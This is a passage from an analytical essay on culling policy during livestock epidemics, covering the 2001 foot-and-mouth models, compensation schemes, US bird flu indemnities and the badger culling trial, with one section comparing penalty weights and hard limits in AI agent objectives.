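The science group discussed vaccinating about 200,000 cattle that were wintering indoors in Cumbria. Their owners would soon turn them out onto pasture that might carry the virus, so there was little time to vaccinate them first. According to Donaldson, the group unanimously wanted the vaccinated cattle to live. The farmers' unions and parts of the food industry opposed vaccination, and the National Audit Office adds that vets and retailers did not give it the support it needed either. By the time the government agreed to the plan, the epidemic had passed its peak.

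Britain rejected vaccination although no one had shown that it would fail. The worry that the disease would spread when cattle went out to spring pasture was reasonable. In the area run from the Leeds control centre, some farms seem to have had undetected infection until late April, when farmers let their cattle out and the local epidemic grew rapidly.

### What the models included

Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London built the model behind the 48-hour rule. They published the model in *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), which describes one pattern of contact between farms before the movement ban and another after it. The model used averages rather than the locations of real farms. It predicted that faster slaughter of suspected animals would slow the epidemic, but that rapid control would need culling or vaccination in a ring around each infected farm. It also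 predicted that culling would work better than vaccination. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* reports that the team favoured a ring of 1.5 kilometres.

Donaldson mainly objects that the model ignored which species each farm kept. Pigs can give off up to 3,000 times as much airborne virus a day as other livestock, according to Mansley, but may need a dose 600 times larger than cattle or sheep to catch the disease from the air. A sheep farm downwind of pigs is therefore in far more danger than a pig farm downwind of sheep. The model also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and shed virus at the full rate until it died, which exaggerates how much a quick cull can prevent.

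Ferguson's later work partly supports this criticism. In *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies on the foot and mouth epidemic*, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson found that the mix of species, the number of animals and the number of separate pieces of land on a farm were central to explaining why some regions fared worse than others. Ferguson told Reuters in July 2001 that all models simplify and that experimental data for adding detail were scarce, according to The Western Producer's *UK accused of overkill in fight against foot-and-mouth* (2001).

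Keeling, Woolhouse and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic*, did model individual farms and their species. In its simplest form, the rate at which infected farm *i* infects farm *j* is

rate<sub>ij</sub> = (S<sub>sheep</sub>N<sub>sheep,j</sub> + S<sub>cow</sub>N<sub>cow,j</sub>) × (T<sub>sheep</sub>N<sub>sheep,i</sub> + T<sub>cow</sub>N<sub>cow,i</sub>) × K(d<sub>ij</sub>)

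N is the number of animals of each species on a farm, S is how easily one animal catches the virus, and T is how strongly it passes the virus on. K falls as the distance d<sub>ij</sub> between the farms grows, and the team estimated it from infections vets had traced. If a cow is ten times as susceptible as a sheep, a farm with 100 cattle faces ten times the risk of a farm with 100 sheep at the same distance from the infected farm.

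The team lacked good data on where the animals were. It took livestock numbers from a June 2000 census, although sheep numbers change greatly over a year. It placed each farm at a single point, usually the farmhouse, and had to estimate which farms shared a boundary. This poorly represented farms with scattered fields, which were common in 2001.

The third model, InterSpread, came from Roger Morris's group at Massey University in New Zealand, working with British government vets. It simulated separate routes of infection, such as animal movements, wind and local contact, whereas Keeling's team had combined them in one curve. That is closer to how vets think about spread, but each route needs its own probability, and nobody had measured most of these in the British epidemic. The model's results also supported killing animals on farms around the infected ones.

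The models' agreement is weaker support for the cull than it seems, because all three depended on the ministry's early records. Dick Sibley, president of the British Cattle Veterinary Association, told Reuters that staff had collected the data under duress, and that most of it came from Cumbria, which might not have resembled the rest of the country.

#### How well a model can pick a farm

In 2008 Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues compared an improved version of Keeling's model with the real epidemic, farm by farm. Starting from the situation on 23 February, the model correctly predicted the final status of 92% of farms. A forecast that nothing would happen anywhere would have done about as well, because the campaign never touched about 94% of British livestock farms.

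The model correctly identified only 5–15% of the farms that reported infection. Two runs of the same model agreed about as poorly, so chance in where the virus lands accounts for much of the error. The model matched regional totals well, so it is useful for deciding how many teams to send to Devon, but it is very weak evidence that any particular neighbouring herd had to be killed.

### Had the spread already slowed?

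Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues make the most damaging claim against the contiguous cull in *Destructive tension* (2011). They argue that the movement ban and ordinary stamping out had already controlled the spread of infection seven days before the cull began.

In an earlier account, Mansley estimates when new infections peaked from the peak in confirmed cases, which came on 27 March. Mansley allows five days for an infected animal to fall ill, so new infections must have peaked by about 22 March. That is four days before the cull if it began on the 26th, or seven if it began on the 29th. Five days is a cautious allowance, because farmers also needed time to notice and report the disease, and a longer allowance would put the peak even earlier. However, vets had just stopped waiting for laboratory results, which may have bunched confirmations together in late March and moved the apparent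 peak.

The critics seem to be right that the contiguous cull did not start the epidemic's decline, but it could still have sped it up. Suppose 200 farms are infected at the turning point. If each farm then infects 0.9 others on average, another 1,800 farms will catch the disease before it dies out. If culling neighbours lowers that average to 0.7, only about 470 will.

Culled neighbouring farms also count as losses. If the teams cull two neighbours for every infected farm, the second case also ends with 2,000 farms losing their animals, the same number as with no neighbour cull. The cull saves farms overall only if the teams cull fewer than two neighbours per infected farm. Between late March and late April, British teams pre-emptively culled three to seven farms for each infected one in districts without the three-kilometre cull. To save farms at that rate, the policy would have needed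 a larger effect on R than in this example.

#### North Cumbria

Critics also point to north Cumbria, which had 700 infected farms and where, according to Mansley, officials never carried out the contiguous cull. Half the farms there kept their animals, and the epidemic rose and fell as it did elsewhere. Sibley similarly said that the disease died down in Cumbria without the contiguous cull while Devon, which had the cull, was still getting cases.

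This is suggestive, but north Cumbria differed in other ways. Officials targeted its sheep in the three-kilometre cull, although they never completed that cull there either. It was also the worst-hit part of the country, so the virus may have slowed partly because so many farms were already empty. A defender of culling neighbouring herds could even argue that so many farms were infected because their neighbours' herds were not culled.

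Other field data fit the critics' account better. In Cumbria, more than half of infections travelled over 1.5 kilometres, too far for a cull of adjoining farms to stop them. Vets also tested sheep from 115 flocks in the three-kilometre cull. Mansley first reported signs of infection in two of these flocks, while the later paper reported them in one. Mansley also reports an analysis in which the time from the first sore on an infected farm to the slaughter of its animals predicted how fast the disease was spreading. This supports the 24-hour half of the rule, which Donaldson and Kitching had accepted.

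A European Parliament committee's draft conclusions similarly called it "controversial and doubtful" whether the 24/48-hour strategy had curbed the epidemic, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*.

#### When vets decided

The closest thing to a direct test of veterinary judgement comes from Cumbria, where vets assessed the risk to each neighbouring farm between 1 May and 30 September. Honhold, Taylor and colleagues (2004) found in *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement* that the vets culled on fewer farms than an automatic rule would have, and killed only part of the stock on some of them. The vets still removed the animals at risk of direct infection and avoided leaving infected ones that might have spread the disease.

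Honhold and colleagues estimate that a neighbouring farm had a 5% risk of catching the virus directly and a 12% risk of catching it indirectly, for example from a vehicle. If the two risks can be added, about five in six neighbouring farms would have escaped infection.

These vets were working when there were only a few cases a day. At the peak, 45 new cases a day with five neighbours each would have meant 225 more farms to assess daily. But a team has to visit a farm anyway to kill its animals, so assessing it first mainly adds the time a vet spends looking round. Each neighbour the vet spares also frees a slaughter team for an infected farm. Donaldson complains that the contiguous cull took scarce vets away from more urgent work.

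The best defence of culling neighbouring herds is that a vet cannot see an infection that is still incubating. A vet can find out whether animals shared a fence or a milk tanker with the infected herd, but will still miss some infections. In the Cumbrian records, at least, the missed infections did little harm.

Kitching and colleagues complain more broadly that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the policy, and they accuse scientists of opportunism. The first charge is fair, because the modellers built and adjusted their models during the epidemic, and the Royal Society's inquiry later said that relying on models developed mid-outbreak was not satisfactory. The charge of opportunism doesn't help to decide whether the cull worked. Each side also had its own advice to defend, since Kitching and Donaldson sat on the same science group as the modellers.

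### The modellers' reply

In 2009 Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic using the actual delays. They tested different versions of the neighbour cull and kept all other culling at 2001 levels. The real epidemic lasted 220 days, and 10,598 farms lost their animals, excluding suspected cases.

| Neighbouring farms culled | Farms losing animals (average) | Range in 95% of runs | Days (average) |
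|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Usual share, lowest-risk farms | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Usual share, at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
| Usual share, highest-risk farms | 9,287 | 7,965–10,743 | 191 |
| All | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |

Even a badly aimed cull saved about 1,700 farms on average. Keeling's team makes a stronger claim on the University of Warwick's *Impact* page, that more than three times as many farms would have suffered if Britain had killed only the animals on infected farms. But that scenario also leaves out the cull of dangerous contacts, which few of the critics oppose.

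The table also supports careful selection. Culling the riskiest neighbours instead of the same number of the safest saved another 2,100 farms, while going on to cull every neighbour saved only 64 more. British teams mostly killed sheep and animals on small farms, although infected farms tended to have cattle. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates, some as low as a few per cent, of the share of pre-emptively culled farms that had any infection. They calculate that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 more farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month.

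If so few of these farms were infected, the cull cannot have worked mainly by finding hidden disease, which was its official purpose. Most of any benefit must have come from killing many healthy herds, which left fewer farms for the virus to infect. Farmers were given a different justification in 2001.

Their best argument for a rule is that an official who doesn't know which kind of outbreak has begun risks far more by culling too little than by culling too much. In simulated outbreaks that started in Devon, culling neighbours reduced the average number of farms losing animals from 1,029 to 469. In Surrey, where there is less livestock, it raised the number from 30 to 32. The argument is based only on the number of farms, however, and depends on nobody vaccinating. With vaccination, Tildesley and colleagues expect a neighbour cull to increase the number of farms that lose their animals,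 because the vaccine would already protect most of those farms.

#### Doubts about the simulated savings

The real epidemic does not confirm these reductions. Its total of 10,598 farms is within the range of most runs without a neighbour cull (9,499 to 16,188). Its length of 220 days is slightly better evidence for the cull, because it is just below the range for those runs.

The analysis is also somewhat circular, because the team fitted its model to an epidemic in which the cull took place. If the model left out anything else that slowed the virus, such as farmers' own caution, the cull could look more effective than it was. Ward (2023), in *A Framework for Incorporating Behavioural Change into Individual-Level Spatial Epidemic Models*, notes that awareness of the epidemic may have reduced transmission beyond the effect of official measures, and that farmers may have relaxed as cases fell,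 which would help to explain the long tail. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* finds that the epidemic's relative growth rate fell steadily with time, as one would expect if much of the slowdown came before the national culls.

Later models disagree about wider culls too. ITIJ's *New strategy to control FMD outbreaks* describes a study in which culling infected farms and vaccinating around them worked best, and ring culling was never effective. But that study tested rings of 3 and 10 kilometres, while the best ring in the 2009 simulations of the national epidemic was 0.8 kilometres wide. Even Ferguson thought the three-kilometre and local culls were inefficient. He told Reuters that culling only infected farms and their neighbours would have spared more than half the slaughtered animals.

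Britain probably did not need to kill the neighbouring herds to stop the epidemic from growing. The cull may have ended the epidemic months sooner, but the models behind that estimate may count the effects of other changes as effects of the cull. The case for an automatic rule is weakest after April, when vets had time to use their judgement and used it well. Even if the cull helped, ministers did not show that it was necessary, because they never tried vaccinating the same farms.

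### Why there was no control group

Once a culling team has killed a healthy herd, nobody can find out whether that herd would have caught the virus. The herds that survived are not a fair comparison, because they often survived for a reason. A vet may have judged them safe, or the teams may have been too busy in that district to reach them.

Laboratory tests on the culled neighbouring herds would have partly answered the question by showing how many were already infected, but officials did not collect such results systematically. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007, *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*) therefore had to assume that farms culled without a diagnosis had not been infectious, even if some were infected. If 3% of the 3,619 neighbouring farms carried the virus, about 110 farms could have been spreading it undetected, and each might have started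 several more infections. If almost none were infected, the cull could have helped only by removing animals that might later have caught and spread the virus.

Pirbright had no spare capacity in the spring, when about 200 volunteers and staff were working long hours on samples from suspected cases. But teams could have frozen a few blood samples from each culled farm to test later. By January 2002 Pirbright and five other laboratories had run six million tests to prove that the virus was gone.

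Testing would not have measured the firebreak effect, which needs a comparison between similar districts with and without the cull. No minister would have agreed to leave some districts unprotected for an experiment. But the teams could not reach every neighbouring farm in time, so officials could have drawn lots to decide which districts came first. Researchers could then have compared the spread around farms where the neighbouring herds were culled early and farms where they were culled late. Accurate maps of fields and the animals in them would also have helped. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* suggests that treating the landscape as uniform was one reason the models so often picked the wrong farms.

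### The inquiry's verdict and later practice

Anderson's inquiry accepted that the culls of apparently healthy animals had helped, noting in its summary that they became very unpopular "despite their contribution to disease control". Anderson did not measure that contribution, and wrote that his job did not include research into the mass of epidemiological data. His verdict therefore carries less weight on whether the cull was necessary than on how the government made the decision, a process he called haphazard and messy.

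He put more emphasis on speed. He thought faster slaughter of infected animals and their close contacts would have limited the damage, although the country would have had a major epidemic even with a perfect response. Scotland and Staffordshire, where officials had planned and rehearsed, coped better than Cumbria.

The ministry's successor published an interim plan in March 2002 that set out who would take command at each level and included vaccination. The government later broadened its legal power to cull. Keeling's team developed a way to estimate, day by day, the chance that each farm has an undetected infection, and intended it to help in the Surrey outbreak of 2007. A reliable estimate would let vets quickly rank the neighbouring farms by risk. The control strategy for Great Britain published by the Welsh Government (2020) has a chapter on when, where and how to vaccinate in an emergency,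 followed by one on pre-emptive culling.

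## Can compensation take the place of a limit?

British law in 2001 required the government to pay for every animal it killed to control the disease. A defender of the neighbour cull could argue that this was enough protection. If the state pays full value for each healthy herd, the owners are no poorer, and a government that is careful with money will not kill herds needlessly. On this view, a cap on the killing only adds the risk of stopping too soon.

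The argument works only if the payments really cover the losses, and if the people who decide on the killing care about the bill.

### What the payments are for

One reason to compensate farmers is fairness, since their herds are killed to protect everyone else's. The other is to encourage them to report the disease instead of hiding it. During the rinderpest epidemic, an Act of 1866 offered owners up to half the value of a sick animal and up to three-quarters of the value of a healthy one. The offer for sick animals was more generous than it may sound, because most cattle with rinderpest died, so a sick cow was worth very little.

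Later rates were more generous. According to Hansard's *Foot and Mouth* (2002), compensation in 2001 was based on an infected animal's value just before it caught the disease, and on any other animal's value just before slaughter. A farmer who reported a sick cow therefore received as much for it as for a healthy one.

The US Department of Agriculture gives poultry farmers a stronger reason to report bird flu quickly. It pays for birds that its rules require farmers to destroy, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. If the virus is spreading through a barn of 50,000 hens, a farmer who reports it after 1,000 deaths is paid for 49,000 hens, while one who waits for 20,000 deaths is paid for 30,000.

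Compensation can also go to the wrong person. On many American farms, a company owns the birds and a contractor raises them. Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service August 15, 2018* (2018) describes a formula that splits the payment between them based on how much of the production cycle is complete.

Owners conceal the disease if the compensation rate is too low. If it is too high, they have less reason to keep the disease out and may even gain from losing their animals.

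### Britain's bill in 2001

The National Audit Office expected the final bill for the 4.2 million animals killed to control the disease, and for materials such as straw, to reach £1,158 million. Individual farmers received from £20 to more than £4 million.

Valuations rose sharply during the epidemic. The average for cattle went from about £500 in the first four weeks to about £1,500 in May, and the average for sheep from £100 to £300 in July. Part of the rise may have been reasonable. A minister in Hansard (2003) repeats the explanation that replacement animals were becoming scarcer and therefore more expensive.

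But the arrangements also encouraged high valuations. The markets were closed, so valuers had no current prices to go by. Farmers could choose their own valuer, and some may have shopped around. Valuers earned 1% of the stock's value, with a minimum of £500 and a maximum of £1,500 a day, so between those limits a higher valuation meant a higher fee.

On 22 March ministers introduced a card of standard compensation rates to speed up slaughter. They set the rates within the top quarter of market prices before the epidemic and expected at least 70% of farmers to accept them, but only 4% did. For the rest, the standard rates became a minimum, because a farmer could take them for poor animals and ask a valuer to price the good ones. The average valuation for cattle rose from £905 when the card was introduced to £1,300 in July, and the government abolished the card at the end of that month. The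 extra money seems to have done little to speed up slaughter.

The Northumberland Committee had noticed the same rise in 1967–68 and recommended that senior valuers monitor prices in each region. The ministry took no steps to appoint any until July 2001.

#### Paying for trapped animals

A separate scheme, meant to relieve the suffering of animals trapped on farms by movement restrictions, paid farmers £205 million for two million animals. Its first rates were up to 90% of those on the standard card, and generally more than the animals would have fetched in an open market. By early April, officials in the Cabinet Office's crisis room were noting that the payments gave farmers a reason to let welfare problems develop. The high rates also added to the suffering by attracting less urgent claims, which filled the queue. Some farmers waited up to six weeks for a collection, and some animals with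 genuine problems died before they were collected, in which case the owner got nothing.

#### Who got nothing

Around 130,000 farms could not move their livestock but had no claim to compensation, because European rules prohibited it. The National Audit Office thought these farms could be worse off than those that qualified for payments, since they had to keep buying feed without any extra income. After all payments, the epidemic still cost farmers an estimated £355 million, about half of it from the movement restrictions. Captain FitzRoy had complained of the same gap in compensation in the 1920s.

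Many farmers who did receive compensation probably got too much. The European Commission examined a sample of high-value claims and other evidence, and concluded that Britain had paid two to three times market value on average. The ministry's successor admitted that the system was flawed but thought the Commission had overstated the problem, which it may have, since high-value claims are not typical. Even so, the Commission refunded only £350 million of the £960 million that Britain claimed for compensation and other costs, such as cleaning farms, according to a 2005 National Audit Office report.

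The compensation bill did little to limit the culling. The government said its priority was to end the epidemic with whatever resources that took, and it believed fast eradication was also the best value for money. The European Union normally refunded 60% of eligible costs, which further weakened the government's incentive to save money. So the 2001 payments met neither condition of the argument for relying on compensation.

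#### The reforms, and who should pay

By 2005 the government had a list of 280 approved valuers, whom it would pay by the hour, and independent monitors to check their work. It also proposed standard rates based on average market prices before an outbreak. Owners of better animals could have them valued in advance at their own expense. The proposal was sensible because it would fix prices before anyone had a reason to inflate them, but it needed a new law and was unlikely to start before 2008.

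Another proposal was a levy on farmers to share the cost of outbreaks, possibly with part of it depending on how well they guarded against disease. Taxpayers would go on paying until such a levy existed. France has not settled who should pay either. On 13 October 2026 its agriculture minister, Annie Genevard, reported progress on a reform of how the country manages animal disease, including how this is funded. Successive outbreaks, including lumpy skin disease, had slowed the work, according to Boursorama's *Grippe aviaire, dermatose* (2026).

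Denmark's order to kill all mink left farmers with no breeding stock and no business to return to, so the market value of the animals would have covered only part of the loss. In January 2021 the government and several other parties agreed to pay for lost future income as well. Their first estimate was roughly 16 to 19 billion kroner, or about 1,000 kroner for every mink in the country. The final sum depended on separate valuations of each farm, which took years, so nobody could have weighed the true cost against the benefit on the evening ministers made the decision.

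### Bird flu in the United States

American policy is to kill all the poultry on a farm infected with highly pathogenic bird flu. Between February 2022 and April 2026 the disease affected 212 million birds and 1,005 commercial flocks, according to WOAH's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026).

The government pays the market value of the birds it orders destroyed. Two documents titled *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* show how the cost grew. The Federal Register published the first, which contains a new rule on payments, in 2024. APHIS, the USDA branch responsible for animal health, published the second in 2025.

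| Since 2022 | By November 2024 | By December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | over $1.4 billion | over $2.3 billion |
| Payments for birds and eggs | $1.25 billion, including some other compensation | $1.53 billion |
| Of which to farms infected more than once | $227 million | $482 million |
| Commercial farms infected at least twice | 67 | 126 |
| Commercial farms infected three times or more | 19 | 39 |

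By the end of 2025, farms with repeated infections had received about 31% of the payments for birds and eggs. That figure probably includes payments for their first infections, so the share paid for reinfections alone is probably lower.

The government worried that some farmers were neglecting precautions because they expected it to cover their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. During the 2014–15 epidemic, the government at first paid in full whether or not a farm had a plan for keeping the virus out. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had such a plan and were following it, and from 2018 state officials audited the paperwork every two years. But a written plan does not show whether anyone has cleaned up the spilled feed that attracts wild birds.

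The rule of December 2024 therefore made payment depend on an inspection of the farm:

- A farm that has had the virus must pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks, and then a video audit every six months until its state is free of the disease.
- A farm in the buffer zone, usually 3 to 10 kilometres from an infected one, must pass a video audit before it brings in new birds.
- A farmer who moves birds into the zone immediately around an infected farm gets nothing for them if they catch the virus within 14 days after the restrictions end.

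A farm that fails the audit can still keep poultry, but the government will not pay for the new birds if they become infected. Smaller farms, such as those with fewer than 75,000 laying hens, are exempt.

Tying compensation to an audit is a better incentive than lowering the rate for everyone. Wild birds were the main source of infection in this epidemic, and even a careful farmer can be unlucky. With an audit, farmers lose money for neglect, which they can avoid, and not for bad luck. The evidence that audits work is weak, though. APHIS found no new infections within 180 days on previously infected farms that had volunteered for an audit, but farmers who volunteer may be more careful anyway.

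The number of farms with repeated infections nearly doubled in the following year. The rule may still have helped, since the virus kept circulating and nobody knows how many farms would have been reinfected without the rule. In 2025 USDA also offered up to $500 million to pay up to 75% of the cost of fixing the most serious weaknesses on farms, according to The National Provisioner's *USDA invests $1 billion in avian influenza strategy*. Paying for prevention avoids some of the moral hazard, because the farmer gets the money for keeping the virus out.

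The campaign group Farm Forward objects that payments for dead birds can subsidize the industrial farming it blames for the epidemic. The objection has some force where the same farms collect payments repeatedly. But even full payment leaves farmers with reasons to avoid infection, because it does not cover the profit they lose when a flock dies before it is fully grown. Ending the payments would also tempt farmers to hide sick birds again.

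At the end of 2025 APHIS asked to continue the audit paperwork for three more years. Culling has continued too. Poultrymed's *Illinois HPAI Outbreak* reports that an outbreak in Illinois in October 2026 led to the deaths of nearly 935,000 laying hens. AG Information Network of the West's *Bird Flu Returns to CA Poultry, Sudden Deaths Reported* (2026) reports that eight flocks in California had tested positive by November, including one on a commercial egg farm. The audits determine who is paid after a cull, but no rule caps the number of birds killed.

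### When a price does better than a cap

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out when a regulator should set a price rather than an amount. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every amount there is normally a price that leads to the same result. The choice matters only when the regulator is unsure what restraint will cost. The amount of restraint then varies with the true cost if the price is fixed, and the expense varies if the amount is fixed.

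Weitzman's measure of the advantage of a price over a fixed amount is

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

σ² is the variance of the error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of restraint. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because the first units prevent the worst harm. A price is better if Δ is positive, and a fixed amount is better if it is negative.

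Suppose a ministry wants its slaughter teams to spare some healthy herds. It expects that sparing the 50th herd will cost £100,000 in tests, guards and extra infections, and that doing so is worth £100,000. The true cost of sparing the 50th herd is equally likely to be £80,000 or £120,000, and the cost rises by £2,000 with each further herd spared. The ministry can order the teams to spare exactly 50 herds, which caps the number they kill, or it can charge them £100,000 for every healthy herd they kill. Under the charge, the teams spare 60 herds if the true cost turns out to be £80,000 and 40 if it turns out to be £120,000.

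In thousands of pounds, σ² is 20² = 400 and C″ is 2. The result depends on how quickly the loss of further herds becomes more serious:

| Benefit of sparing one more herd falls by | Δ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 with each herd | −50 + 100 = 50 | the charge, by £50,000 |
| £6,000 with each herd | −300 + 100 = −200 | the cap, by £200,000 |

The first row might describe ordinary commercial herds, where losing ten more is about as bad as losing the previous ten. The second is closer to the case of a rare breed, where each further loss brings it nearer to extinction. In general, the cap does better if marginal harm rises faster than the marginal cost of restraint, and the price does better if the marginal cost rises faster. If the marginal cost rises extremely fast, the choice hardly matters, because the teams spare nearly the same number of herds either way.

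Weitzman thought planners would often prefer fixed amounts to prices, because fixed amounts are better at preventing very bad mistakes. He gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster. But prices become more attractive when many separate producers have unrelated costs, because those with lower costs do more. This reasoning favours financial incentives for everyday precautions on thousands of farms, and a cap on a harm that nobody could make good.

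The comparison also assumes that whoever makes the decision pays for it. Compensation from the treasury fits that assumption poorly, because the official who orders a cull does not pay the farmers. In 2001, the government as a whole had also decided not to let the expense hold it back.

### A penalty weight is a price

The penalty in an AI agent's objective does fall on the decision-maker. Its weight is therefore a price in Weitzman's sense, with the same weakness. In the room with six squares, walking around the vase takes the robot two extra steps, so a penalty of five points for breaking it is enough. In a larger room where the detour takes ten extra steps, the robot would break the vase. A ban protects the vase in both rooms, though the owner of a cheap vase might prefer the shorter route.

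A weight and a limit lead to the same behaviour only if the designer knows how much reward the system will lose through restraint. Even then, sometimes no weight can match the limit. If the owner will accept one broken vase in every ten runs, a penalty below two points makes the robot in the small room break the vase every time, and a penalty above two makes it always go around. At exactly two points, it has no preference. Weitzman mentions the same exception, that there may be no price that produces certain amounts.

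Designers can let the weight adjust itself during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that must keep working when someone tampers with what they observe. They point out that training with a fixed weight amounts to solving a constrained decision problem while holding the price of harm constant. The standard way to find the right price is to solve

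max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>λ≥0</sub> [J(π) − λ(J<sub>C</sub>(π) − d)]

As before, J is the expected reward, J<sub>C</sub> the expected harm, d the limit and λ the weight. The program improves the policy, then checks the harm. It raises λ if the harm is above d and lowers λ if the harm is below d.

Adjusting the penalty weight by trial and error works well in a simulator, where the robot can break thousands of imaginary vases before the weight settles. Weitzman notes that the choice between setting prices and setting amounts stops mattering if planners can adjust continually and everyone responds immediately. An epidemic doesn't allow this, because by the time a ministry learned that its charge for killing healthy herds was too low, the herds would be dead. An agent working on the only copy of someone's file could also destroy it before the penalty was corrected, so harms of this sort need a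 limit before the agent starts.

A penalty also compensates no one. The robot's score falls by five points, and the owner still has a broken vase. Users get something back only if a person or a company pays them, and that payment will restrain the agent only if its designers also build the cost into its objective. An operator who promised to pay would then have to price something that no longer exists, as valuers did in 2001. Agreeing on the value of important files beforehand, as the British government proposed for pedigree animals, would make the payment fairer and help the designers decide how large the penalty should be.

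## Which harms the culling rules left out

Payments, penalties and caps apply only to harm that somebody counts. Researchers who favour a general penalty on change doubt that anyone can list every important harm in advance. Livestock epidemics offer a partial test of that doubt, because auditors, doctors and scientists later looked for harms that the original plans had missed.

### Badgers and the farms next door

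Badgers carry bovine tuberculosis (TB) and can pass it to cattle. From 1998 to 2005 the British government ran the Randomised Badger Culling Trial to find out whether killing them would help. *Spatial Targeting for Bovine Tuberculosis Control* describes the design. The trial used 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, all in parts of England where cattle TB was common, and grouped them in sets of three. In each set, chance decided which area got which treatment:

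- **Proactive culling:** teams killed badgers on all accessible land about once a year.
- **Reactive culling:** teams killed badgers only on or near farms with recent outbreaks in cattle.
- **Survey only:** teams killed no badgers.

The trial had a control group, which the contiguous cull of 2001 lacked. In 2007 the scientists in charge reported about 23% fewer outbreaks in cattle inside the proactively culled areas than in the survey-only areas, but about 25% more on land up to two kilometres outside the culled areas. Ministers stopped reactive culling in November 2003, after an interim analysis found 27% more outbreaks in the reactively culled areas than in areas without culling.

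The usual explanation is that culling breaks up the groups in which badgers live and defend territories. The survivors then range more widely and meet more badgers and cattle, so each infected survivor can spread the disease further. A proactive cull leaves most of its survivors around the edge of the culled area, whereas a reactive cull leaves many of them close to the farms it was meant to protect.

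Whether such a cull is worthwhile depends on how far beyond its boundary one counts outbreaks. If the culled area is a circle of 100 square kilometres, the two-kilometre belt around it covers about 84. If there would have been 100 outbreaks inside and 84 in the belt without a cull, the cull prevents 23 and causes 21, a net gain of two. In an area ten times as large, with 1,000 outbreaks inside and 237 in the belt, it prevents 230 and causes 59, a net gain of 171. An official who looked only inside the boundary would see the same 23% reduction in both cases.

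The result also depends on how long researchers measure the effects. In *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling*, Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010) followed the same areas after culling ended. The harm on adjoining land disappeared. The benefit inside the culled areas grew at first, then faded, and after three years they could no longer detect it.

#### Did the cull work at all?

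Statisticians dispute even the benefit inside the culled areas. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* and concluded that culling had made no difference. A month later, Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024) defended the original finding in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*. Their better-fitting models gave a probability of 91.2% to 99.5% that proactive culling had reduced outbreaks inside the areas. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues also found a consistently high probability that culling had increased outbreaks on neighbouring land.

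The sceptics replied in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2025). They object that Mills's team analysed the number of outbreaks instead of the rate, used models that fit the data too closely, made errors in the Bayesian analysis, and counted only confirmed outbreaks. They say the effect disappears when one counts all outbreaks.

The worry about overfitting is reasonable, because the trial had only ten proactive areas and ten controls, and a model with many adjustable terms can fit chance differences between them that look like an effect. The choice between confirmed and total outbreaks is harder to settle. Total outbreaks include more false alarms, which could hide a real effect, but farmers face restrictions in either case. The benefit is probably less certain than ministers assumed when they later licensed culls across much of England.

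Those culls have ended. Defra's *Government announces TB Eradication Strategy refresh to end the badger cull* (2024) reports that more than 230,000 badgers and 278,000 cattle were killed over the previous decade to control bovine TB. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that only one licence remained, in Cumbria, and that nobody had authorised culling under it that year (Hansard). On 5 November the government adopted a strategy to rid England of the disease by 2038. Farmers, vets, scientists, industry and government drew it up together, according to TB Hub's *2026 recommended bovine TB strategy* (2026).

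England's bovine TB strategy aims to start vaccinating cattle by 2030 and to vaccinate badgers in priority areas, but it does not rule out killing badgers again. Headwaters Wire's *Government adopts strategy to make England bovine TB-free by 2038* (2026) reports that the strategy recommends a framework for deciding on future lethal control. The government also said that new outbreaks had fallen by a fifth in a year. Earlier culls, cattle testing and chance could all have contributed to that fall, so it doesn't settle the argument over culling. The campaign group Born Free sees no clear evidence that culling ever controlled the disease, while critics quoted by Case (2026), in *Can England's updated TB strategy deliver by 2038?*, fear that England is giving up one control before showing that the next one works.

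### Beyond the farm in 2001

The badger trial paused for a year because its staff had to help fight the foot-and-mouth epidemic. The ministry also suspended routine TB testing of cattle and the slaughter of infected ones, which helped TB to spread. TB in cattle had risen sharply by the time this work resumed in January 2002, according to *'Big science' in the field*.

#### Empty hotels

Tourism suffered the largest losses. The ministry had planned for no more than ten infected farms at a time. Its planners had given little thought to businesses other than farms and had not formally consulted other government departments.

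At the end of February 2001 the government let local authorities close footpaths even where there was no disease, and a corrected order on 2 March let them close every path in their area at once. Anderson found no explicit veterinary or scientific advice behind this. Farmers' leaders had demanded the closures, and MPs from all parties supported them. The National Trust also supported them at first, but later called the policy "the most costly decision of the entire outbreak".

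By 26 February, staff in the environment department knew that closing the countryside would hurt the whole rural economy, in which tourism was bigger than farming. On 2 March the Countryside Agency, a public body, warned that the cost could reach £2 billion. The agency later told Anderson that the agriculture ministry had opposed the warning. The Cabinet first discussed tourism on 14 March, and ministers did not revoke the last blanket closures until July.

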